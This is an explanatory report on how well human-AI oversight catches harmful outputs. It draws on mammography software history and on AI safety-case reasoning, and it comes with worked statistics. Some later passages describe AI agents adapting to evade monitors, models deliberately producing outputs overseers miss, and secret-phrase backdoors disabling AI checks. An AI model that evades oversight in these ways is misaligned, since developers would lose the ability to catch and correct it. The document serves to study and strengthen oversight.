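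More useful information didn't reliably produce better human-AI teams either. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate AI models. One model used two details of the houses that people couldn't interpret, so it had more to add. It reduced people's errors by 6.2% of the sale price and the other model reduced them by 6.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped significantly more only when the interface highlighted where the model had information that people lacked. Like the union score, the value of information is only an upper limit, but it accounts for how much different errors matter.

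Guo and colleagues also suggest comparing systems across a wide range of costs when people disagree about what the costs are. Of five models for diagnosing heart problems from chest X-rays, one was the most informative at every cost ratio they tried. In the 10,000-action example, the AI alone beats the human alone at every ratio because it catches more and raises fewer false alarms, but the choice between the either-flags and both-flag rules depends on the costs.

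### Whether reviewers stay vigilant

All these figures depend on the reviewer catching 70% of harmful actions. Researchers would usually measure that rate on a test set where harm is common, but people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

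*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but they could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common. Smaller studies found larger shifts in willingness to report, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

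In the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer flags an action when the evidence of harm passes a threshold. If the reviewer in the example raised that threshold by half a standard deviation, the catch rate would fall from 70% to 51% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 3.7%. The either-flags rule would then catch 90 harmful actions instead of 94, with 847 false alarms instead of 1,436. That would be better overall if a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, but worse if it were as bad as 300.

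The shift was larger in studies that told people after each decision whether they were right. In some related tasks without feedback, people instead reported rare targets more readily. Reviewers of AI agents may wait months to learn that they missed something, so their thresholds might not shift as those of laboratory participants do. Most of these experiments also used images, and reading an agent's transcript is a different task.

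Attention can fade quickly in work with AI agents too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. A test set full of errors would keep reminding reviewers to look closely. Requiring people to judge each case themselves first may not solve the problem, since it did not make physicians' oversight more effective in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

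### Paying people to look for rare errors

Reviewers may also have less reason to try as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company might therefore rationally choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or drop human review and accept occasional failures.

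Suppose checking a case properly takes effort that a reviewer values at 10 cents, and corrects 70% of the AI's errors. The employer pays the reviewer a fixed amount for every correct final answer. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance of payment by 3.5 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least $2.86 (0.10 / 0.035) to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the payment has to be at least $143, and a reviewer who approved every answer unread would still be paid for 99.9% of them.

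*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem is general. With a fixed payment per correct answer, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy may slow the growth, but the required pay still has no upper limit as *p* approaches zero. Spot checks on ordinary cases don't avoid this, because the AI is nearly always right on those too. The proof assumes pay can't be negative, which rules out fining reviewers for missed errors.

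Their solution is to plant errors. The employer shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer on a small random share of cases and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 2% of cases contain planted errors, a bonus of $7.14 would make checking worthwhile in the example (0.10 / (0.02 × 0.7)). Bonuses would then average 10 cents per case, however rare the AI's own errors became. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without checking the answer, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes.

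The scheme was tested on simulated reviewers who respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Evidence from people is mixed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets into a screening task did no better than having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as hard to reduce. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced it, which gives some support to paying reviewers for what they catch.

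Planted errors also let a developer measure how vigilant reviewers are during ordinary work. With 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error on a 70% catch rate is about nine percentage points. But adding 100 harmful actions to the example's 10,000 actions would double the rate at which reviewers encounter harm. The measured catch rate might therefore apply only while the developer keeps planting errors.

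## Mammography: forecasts of combined reading against results in clinics

Breast screening offers a direct test of whether counting a case as caught when either the human or the AI would have caught it predicts results in practice. In the late 1990s, US radiologists began using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Developers forecast its benefit by running it on old mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, from women later diagnosed with cancer. Researchers then compared how many cancers clinics found with and without it.

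A radiologist who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for more tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recall, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall.

### Forecasts from old mammograms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a system called ImageChecker in June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes it as a check for oversights, in which the radiologist finishes reading the mammogram and then looks at the system's marks.

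Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected the earlier mammograms of 427 women whose cancers radiologists had found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists reviewed these mammograms without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 warranted a recall. The detection software correctly marked 89 of those 115, or 77%.

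Burhenne estimated the original radiologists' sensitivity at 79% (427 out of 542) by counting the 427 cancers as caught and the 115 as missed. If the radiologists had acted on every correct mark, their sensitivity would have been 95% (516 out of 542). This union score is calculated only on cancers, so a program that marked every part of every image would score 100%.

Burhenne concluded that the software could prevent 77% of missed cancers without more recalls. The evidence on recalls came from 14 radiologists, who recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed the software and 7.6% afterwards. But the 77% came from old images of known cancers. Neither part of the study counted cancers that a radiologist found because the software had marked them.

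The developers of a rival system, Second Look, tried to allow for correct marks that a radiologist would dismiss. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) sets out the calculation:

1. Three radiologists each reviewed 377 mammograms that clinics had passed as normal or benign in the two years before a screening that led to a cancer diagnosis.
2. In 177 cases, at least one of the three recommended more tests at the place where the cancer later appeared.
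3. The software marked 62.7% of those 177 cancers, or 111.
4. Each marked cancer counted in proportion to how many of the three radiologists had picked it out, which reduced the 111 to 80.3.
5. Dividing by 306, the largest number of cancers that might have been visible in hindsight, gave a 26.2% reduction in missed cancers.

Step 4 in effect assumes a capture rate of 72% (80.3 out of 111). The FDA document describes the result as a minimum, because a panel member who overlooked a cancer might have acted on a mark. But the panel was also very ready to recommend tests. At least one member did so in 313 of the 377 cases, and in 136 of those, no recommendation matched the cancer's location. A radiologist in a clinic, who sees many marks and hardly any cancers, may be much quicker to dismiss marks.

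In a separate study, ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms before and after seeing the marks. They first recommended tests for 657 women, then for 20 more after seeing the marks. The FDA document doesn't report how many of those 20 women had cancer. At a typical rate of about five cancers per 1,000 women, the whole group would have had about 20 cancers, of which radiologists might have missed five. Preventing 26% of those misses would mean finding about one extra cancer, so the study was far too small to check the forecast.

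Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, report the same case numbers as the FDA document but count 123 missed cancers instead of 306. The 80 recovered cancers are therefore 65% of the misses in their paper and 26% in the FDA document. Brem and colleagues conclude that the software "significantly improved" detection, based on an estimate that sensitivity would rise from 75.4% to 91.4%, though no radiologist read a mammogram with the marks to produce that estimate.

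The FDA (2002) also approved a more cautious label for ImageChecker. The old label stated that the system could lead to early detection of 30,500 additional cancers for every 100,000 that screening found. The new one referred to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers found in women who had been screened 9 to 24 months before. Screening eventually found these cancers, so the software could have found them sooner but would not have added to the total.

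Publicity often dropped such qualifications. RSNA's press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) describes a study in which the software retrospectively marked 71% of missed cancers.

### What happened in clinics

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for computer-aided detection software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), which puts the software's cost at over $400 million a year.

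Seven US facilities that adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002 provide an early before-and-after comparison. Lehman and colleagues made a much larger comparison of digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with the software and 129,807 without it.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven facilities: sensitivity** | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| **Seven facilities: specificity** | 90.2% | 87.2% |
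| **Seven facilities: cancers found per 1,000 mammograms** | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| **Lehman and colleagues: sensitivity** | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| **Lehman and colleagues: specificity** | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| **Lehman and colleagues: cancers found per 1,000** | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms and biopsies rose by 20%. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer. A study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity well.

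Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any measure of accuracy, even after leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Neither comparison was randomized, so the clinics or patients may have differed in other ways. Still, the 16-point gain that Brem and colleagues had forecast would be very hard to miss in data of this size.

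Lehman and colleagues also explain why the marks were hard to use. Even if the software improved sensitivity by 20%, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, radiologists would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

Some studies in clinics were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported on Timothy Freer's study of 12,860 women, in which radiologists found 20% more cancers with the software. The radiologists recorded a decision, then looked at the software's marks and reconsidered. This design counts the extra cancers found using the marks, but it can't count any that radiologists miss in the first reading because they rely on the software to check it. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study led by Gromet, which found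 higher sensitivity for single readers using the software, with only a small increase in recalls.

The strongest favourable evidence is CADET II, a randomised trial in England. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers (87.2%), while two readers without it found 199 (87.7%). The single reader recalled 3.9% of women for further tests, and the two readers recalled 3.4%. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways, which makes the comparison precise.

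CADET II supports replacing the second reader with software, but it didn't test one reader working without software, so it doesn't directly measure what the software's marks added. The English readers also recalled far fewer women than the US radiologists did, so they may have had more to gain from a prompt to look again, though the trial can't confirm this.

### How marks changed readers' decisions

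The forecasts assumed that the software's marks could only add to the cancers a radiologist found. According to the FDA document on Second Look, the system doesn't increase the potential for missed cancers if radiologists use it as the label directs.

Experiments in Britain cast doubt on that assumption. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers judge 60 cases with ImageChecker's marks. Thirty cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Nineteen other readers judged the same cases without marks.

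| Cancers | Recalled with marks | Recalled without marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Software marked the cancer** (10) | 81% | 90% |
| **Software marked only other places** (11) | 53% | 66% |
| **Software marked nothing** (9) | 21% | 46% |

Overall sensitivity was 52% with marks and 68% without. Excluding six cancers that were probably impossible to see, it was 61% with marks and 73% without. The researchers couldn't assign readers at random, because they planned the group without marks only after seeing the poor results of the group with marks. Readers with marks did worse even on the cancers that the software had marked. That could be chance, but it could also mean that these readers were less able or more reluctant to recall. The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing, as would be expected if readers relied on it.

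ImageChecker averaged about two marks per case in earlier tests, so a case without marks stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers searched such cases less carefully, or noticed something but were reassured by the lack of a mark. Their instructions were to read the images normally before looking at the marks. Some readers seem not to have noticed how often the software was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in an earlier trial, and five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

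*The message matters* describes the same pattern in other experiments, where correct marks reduce misses, but people miss more cancers when the software fails than they would without it.

These effects can cancel out in an average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without marks. The original analysis had found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. In the reanalysis, the marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, and lowered it by 14.5 percentage points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder ones.

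The researchers set the boundaries between these groups after seeing the results, and six readers is a small number, so the loss among skilled readers needs confirming. Their finding that the readers' and the software's errors overlapped is firmer. Without the software's marks, the less skilled readers recalled 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the harder ones. The software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, where readers most needed help.

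CAD marks can also raise sensitivity simply by making readers more willing to recall patients. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) tested 19 radiologists on a set that included 31 *interval cancers*, cancers diagnosed between screenings after a normal result. The marks raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1% and the recall rate from 16.9% to 23.9%.

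### Current AI and the workflows around it

Newer AI systems can give a whole mammogram a risk score, which clinics can use to decide who should read it. Researchers have simulated deferral rules based on this kind of output. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the AI decide the cases it is certain about and refer the rest to a radiologist. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues) presents CoDoC, which uses an AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's answer and a clinician's. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC as part of a "hypothetical future clinical workflow".

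Simulations like these reuse decisions that radiologists made during ordinary work, so they can't show how the same radiologists would read if they received only the uncertain cases, or knew that an AI had already cleared the others.

The main trial in clinics, MASAI, randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the AI's output as they read.

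*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The later results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* were clearer, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and false positives did not rise significantly. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

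Interval cancers fell by 12%, which could be due to chance. They are less common than cancers found at screening, so a 12% fall amounts to less than 0.6 per 1,000 women, while AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. If the 12% is about right, most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, since most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

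*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of the PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women in Germany. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of about 18%. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the result. The German programme requires two radiologists to read every mammogram, so the AI did not replace either of them.

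Forecasts of how many more cancers AI would find have been fairly accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader in Britain with Google's AI and forecast a 17.7% increase in detection. PRAIM found almost exactly the same increase, though the match is partly luck because the software and workflow were different. When the researchers ran Google's AI at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. A simulation with the old threshold would have given the wrong forecast for those sites.

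Forecasts based on missed cancers did much worse. On past mammograms, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score, 10, to 45.0% of interval cancers. Under union scoring, all of these count as caught. In MASAI, mammograms that scored 10 got a second reader as well as the AI's support, yet interval cancers fell by only 12%, about a quarter of the reduction union scoring would predict. The comparison is rough because the women were different and the 12% is uncertain.

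A high AI score may come from a part of the image away from the cancer, so it doesn't mean that a radiologist could have found the cancer. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, therefore had two radiologists review 429 interval cancers to check whether the AI had located each one correctly and whether any sign of it was visible at the earlier screening.

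Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the failures that AI and radiologists share. A newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed almost the same, at 44.5%.

A third workflow comes closest to union scoring. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. The first judgements were independent, and the conference then chose between them, a choice that union scoring assumes is always correct.

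In MASAI, PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD, people made the final decision. MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD used the AI's score to direct human attention to particular mammograms, whereas the older software put marks on most of them. Directing attention this way probably contributed to the better results, but the AI had also improved, and no trial has tested the old software in the new workflows. The deferral rules of Leibig and Dvijotham remain largely untested by these studies, because the AI did not clear mammograms without a human reader.

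### What carries over to other kinds of oversight

Cancer registries record who was later diagnosed with cancer, so researchers can count many of the cases that both the radiologist and the software missed. Even so, the large study by Lehman and colleagues came out 17 years after the FDA approved ImageChecker. A developer overseeing AI agents may never learn about sabotage that every reviewer missed, so an equally mistaken forecast of what oversight would catch could go unchallenged for longer.

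Screening is also repetitive, since radiologists read hundreds of similar images a week and look for a disease that changes little. Google's AI still needed a new threshold at new sites, and AI agents can change far more with each new model.

Unlike a tumour, an AI agent trying to hide harm might adapt to the software that checks for it. Suppose software marks 90% of cancers, and readers recall 81% of marked cancers and 21% of unmarked ones, the rates in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. Readers would catch 75% overall. If the software marked none of the cancers, they would catch 21%, fewer than the 46% that readers caught on the same unmarked cancers without software. The cancers in that experiment were unusually hard, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over, but an adversary could exploit reviewers' same tendency to rely on a monitor that raises no alarm.

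Other differences favour AI oversight. An agent's transcript may contain everything a reviewer needs, whereas some cancers are not visible on a mammogram. Developers can also plant harmful actions with known outcomes and randomly vary what reviewers see, so they could run in weeks the kind of comparison that took screening researchers years.

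## Using a union score in a safety case

Developers of mammography software treated cancers that someone could have caught as cancers that clinics would catch. An AI developer could make the same mistake in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

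Suppose a developer writes, "Harmful outputs are caught, because humans and AI together detect 78% of them." The 78% is the union score from the study by Shi and colleagues, who did not use it this way.

### What the argument leaves out

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The sample argument has an objective, but no definition of harmful outputs and no limit on how many the developer can miss. It has no scope, and it links its one piece of evidence to the objective with the word "because" instead of an argument.

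*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found a similar gap in published work on AI safety cases. One framework uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough.

To get from the 78% to the claim, the developer would have to show that:

1. The 78% refers to harmful outputs, not to accuracy on a mixed test set.
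2. When the human and the AI disagree, the correct judgement decides what happens.
3. Reviewers judge as well, and as independently, in daily work as they did in the test.
4. Harmful outputs in use resemble those in the test, including the most serious ones.
5. The model hasn't learned to produce harmful outputs that both checks miss.
6. The model, the reviewers and the task haven't changed since the test.
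7. The deployment can tolerate the other 22%.

The study's actual figure does not meet the first condition on this list. Only 1,210 of its 3,957 items (31%) come from the datasets about deception, sabotage and unsafe robot actions, and some of those are harmless cases. Many of the remaining items test cultural knowledge or fact-finding.

Whether a 22% miss rate is acceptable in a deployment depends on how much damage one miss can do. Buhl and colleagues make this a separate step in their argument about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They first argue that the agent will rarely give wrong answers and that its error rate won't drift upwards. They then argue that a few errors can't do unacceptable damage, partly because the agent works in an offline data centre that the developer regularly resets.

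Missing 22% is much harder to defend when one miss could be disastrous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. It splits this probability into the chance that an AI system makes at least one competent attempt to cause a catastrophe, and the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one and shuts the system down.

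If oversight catches 78% of attempts and the rest succeed, each attempt has a 22% chance of success. To keep the overall risk below 0.1%, the chance of any attempt must be below about 0.45% (0.1% / 0.22), so the safety case would rest mostly on evidence that the system won't try. If the developer left the system running after each caught attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 92% (1 − 0.78¹⁰), compared with 22% for a single attempt.

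### What a union score does support

A low union score is good evidence against a plan. If a safety case needs 95% of judgements to be correct and the union score is 78%, no rule for choosing between the human and AI answers can meet that requirement.

Josef Chen turns this into a test that a developer can run before building any such rule. The test uses the lower confidence limit on the rate of shared failures. The humans and Sonnet both failed on about 870 of the 3,957 items (22.0%), which gives a lower 95% limit of about 20.9%. A rule that picks one of their answers would therefore score at most about 79.1% on items like these. The calculation treats the items as independent draws and assumes that the reference answers are right. Wrong reference answers could make the 79.1% maximum too low.

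The developer can also use the shared failures to decide where to look for new evidence or tools. On the test items, the humans and Sonnet both failed on 143 of the 371 Liar's Bench items (39%), 60 of the 511 SafeAgentBench items (12%) and 16 of the 106 SHADE-Arena items (15%). On Liar's Bench, which tests the detection of deceptive messages, even a perfect rule for choosing between the human and Sonnet judgements would gain only 14.6 points. A new source of evidence could help with the 39% of items on which both failed.

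After removing items with wrong reference answers, experts can ask what would have settled each remaining case. Reviewers might have needed a missing log, or a way to search a transcript too long to read. For systems that outperform their overseers, Shi and colleagues suggest having AI generate evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify, so they can judge answers they couldn't have produced.

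A developer choosing an additional check should test the candidates on the harmful outputs that the human and the AI both miss. Suppose check A catches 80% of all harmful outputs but only 20% of these shared misses, while check B catches 40% overall but 50% of the shared misses. If 22% of harmful outputs are shared misses, A could add 4.4 percentage points to the union score and B could add 11. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) made the same point about mammography software, which could be very useful if it were especially good at the cancers readers find hardest, even if it were much worse at the rest.

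### Possible catches reported as actual ones

In the sample argument, "detect" includes every case in which either the human or the AI was right, whether or not anyone would have acted on the right answer. Strigini and colleagues separate noticing a problem from judging it correctly. In their simplest model of a radiologist working with detection software,

P(cancer missed) = P(neither notices it) + P(at least one notices it, but the radiologist misjudges it)

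If the human, the AI or both notice 78% of harmful outputs, but the person making the final decision wrongly dismisses a quarter of those, the team catches 58.5% and misses 41.5% (22 + 0.25 × 78). Strigini and colleagues doubted even this model, because seeing the software's marks may change how a radiologist reads an image.

One remedy is to report what a real procedure achieved on new cases. The deferral rules Shi and colleagues tested produced no gain on average.

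The other remedy is to adopt the either-flags rule, under which the union score on harmful outputs is the actual catch rate. But a person has to judge every output without seeing the AI's verdict, nobody can overrule an objection, and the developer has to accept the false alarms.

The developer should always report false alarms alongside the catch rate, because someone who objects at random will also catch harmful outputs.

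### Averages and rare, severe harm

An overall catch rate is a poor measure of how well overseers catch rare types of harm. Suppose a test has 950 minor harmful outputs and 50 severe ones. If the overseers catch 760 of the minor ones (80%) and 20 of the severe ones (40%), the overall rate is 78%. If they missed every severe one, the overall rate would still be 76%.

The mix of cases also affects the score. If 90% of the cases in a deployment were like SafeAgentBench and 10% were like Liar's Bench, the union score for the humans and Sonnet would be about 86%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 64%. Strigini and colleagues recommend estimating failure rates separately for each class of case and weighting them by how common each class is in use. They warn that the mix can also change how people perform, so reweighting won't fully correct for a different mix.

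Clymer and colleagues recommend a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes, as in aviation, where a standard grid combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood. A developer could set a required catch rate for each severity level before testing. The strictest requirements need many test cases. For example, to show with 95% confidence that overseers miss fewer than 1% of severe cases, they would have to catch every case in a test of about 300.

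Even 300 cases won't reveal a failure that occurs once in a million outputs. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a brake cable that never snaps in testing but eventually snaps in one of the many cars on the road. Carmakers can fit a separate brake system to each wheel so that no single failure is disastrous. Developers could similarly set up their AI systems so that several must fail before serious harm is possible, but this protects people only if the systems don't all fail at once.

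### Independence between checks

Suppose the developer adds an automatic filter that catches 90% of harmful outputs by itself. Multiplying the share that both the human and the AI miss by the share that the filter misses gives 22% × 10% = 2.2%, so the developer might claim that the three checks together catch almost 98%. But the filter may do worse on the outputs that the human and the AI missed. If it catches only 60% of those, 8.8% of harmful outputs get through, four times as many. The separate catch rates don't rule out 10% getting through, in which case the human and the AI would add nothing to the filter.

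Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai also checked seven methods of making AI safe against seven general ways such methods can fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the methods would fail together.

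Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment on this question. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threat. In a million tests, 23 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict, and in some tests eight failed together. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

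Programs written by AI have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs from twelve models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Two copies of the same model can be almost useless as separate checks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where either did. The handover itself may have caused some of this overlap. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no clear further difference.

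*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how the nuclear industry requires layers of protection to be independent, so that one cause can't defeat several of them. Plant operators can use equipment from different manufacturers for this reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results suggest that AI developers can't rely on changing suppliers, and need to measure how much the failures of their safeguards overlap.

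Clymer and colleagues give a formula that doesn't assume independence. For two checks A and B,

P(A or B works) = 1 − [1 − P(A works | B fails)] × [1 − P(B works)]

If B is the human-AI pair and A is the filter, the result is 1 − (0.4 × 0.22) = 91.2%. The 0.4 assumes that the filter catches 60% of the harmful outputs that the human and the AI both missed. The developer estimates that 60% by running the filter on such outputs, and the estimate will be rough if there are few of them. If a filter caught ten of 16, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 39% to 82%.

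With many checks, a developer may not have enough data to measure every combination of failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest reliability consistent with the joint results the developer does have. For a four-stage system, adding four measurements of how the stages behaved together to an initial ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%. They also prove that a guarantee from a fitted statistical model of the overlap can be too high, and that collecting more data may only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

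The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence, but considers this approach unlikely to be sufficient on its own.

### Models trained against their overseers

Researchers usually measure a union score on a fixed set of test items. But if developers use the overseers' judgements to train a model, training will remove more of the harmful outputs that the overseers catch than of those they miss.

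Suppose that the overseers catch 95% of obvious harmful outputs and 10% of subtle ones, and that training eliminates every kind of output they catch and leaves the rest unchanged. The table starts with 100 harmful outputs.

| | Before training | Caught | After training | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious** | 80 | 76 | 4 | 3.8 |
| **Subtle** | 20 | 2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | 100 | 78 (78%) | 22 | 5.6 (25%) |

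The training cut harmful outputs by 78%. The overseers are as good as before, but they now catch only a quarter of the harmful outputs that remain. A developer who applied the original 78% to the trained model would count the same benefit twice.

All of this can happen without the model intending it. A model that deliberately chose outputs its overseers would miss could avoid the obvious kind, which would reduce the catch rate to 10%.

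In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, AI systems debate whether the agent's answers are true, people judge the debates, and the developer keeps training the agent on the results. The harmful actions left to the agent are those this process doesn't catch. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the process will fail, so they assume that each remaining error does as much damage as possible. They expect random errors in human judgement to cancel out during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that exploit human biases, because the agent can learn to take advantage of them.

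Pairing people with AI may protect against some attacks better than others. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons why AI systems that check each other could all fail at once. They may have learned from similar data, for instance, or someone may have trained them to misbehave when they see a secret phrase. A secret phrase that disabled every AI check would probably have no effect on a person, but a false report backed by convincing evidence could fool both people and AI systems.

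For a model under this kind of pressure, the developer needs testers who actively search for harmful outputs that get past both the human and the AI. The testers should be able to learn from their failures and try again, and the developer should report the catch rate for their most successful strategy. Keeping one check out of training also helps, because the developer can use it to measure whether the others have become less effective. Testers will never think of every strategy, so their best result is a lower limit on what a capable model could achieve.

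The people who wrote the safety case may not be the best people to look for its flaws. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would review alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. They disagree mainly about which documents to use, and either way a catch rate is more convincing if outsiders have tried hard to lower it.

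### When a score expires

Engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model. They warn against "paper safety", where the safety case only confirms a decision the developer has already made.

A union score is especially likely to go out of date because it describes a particular model working with particular people. The developer should measure it again after:

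- replacing or retraining the model, or the AI that checks it
- changing the prompts, the tools or the reviewers' interface
- hiring different reviewers, or changing their time limits or pay
- giving the system new kinds of work or new permissions

Even an unchanged system can need a new test when its setting changes, as Google's mammography AI did at new clinics.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose defining the conditions under which a guarantee holds and having the system check them before it acts. In one example, the conditions for a care-home robot include the lighting and which rooms are open. If the conditions aren't met, the robot has to restrict its plan or hand over to a person. An oversight score could have similar limits, such as the types of task and the length of transcript in the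 test.

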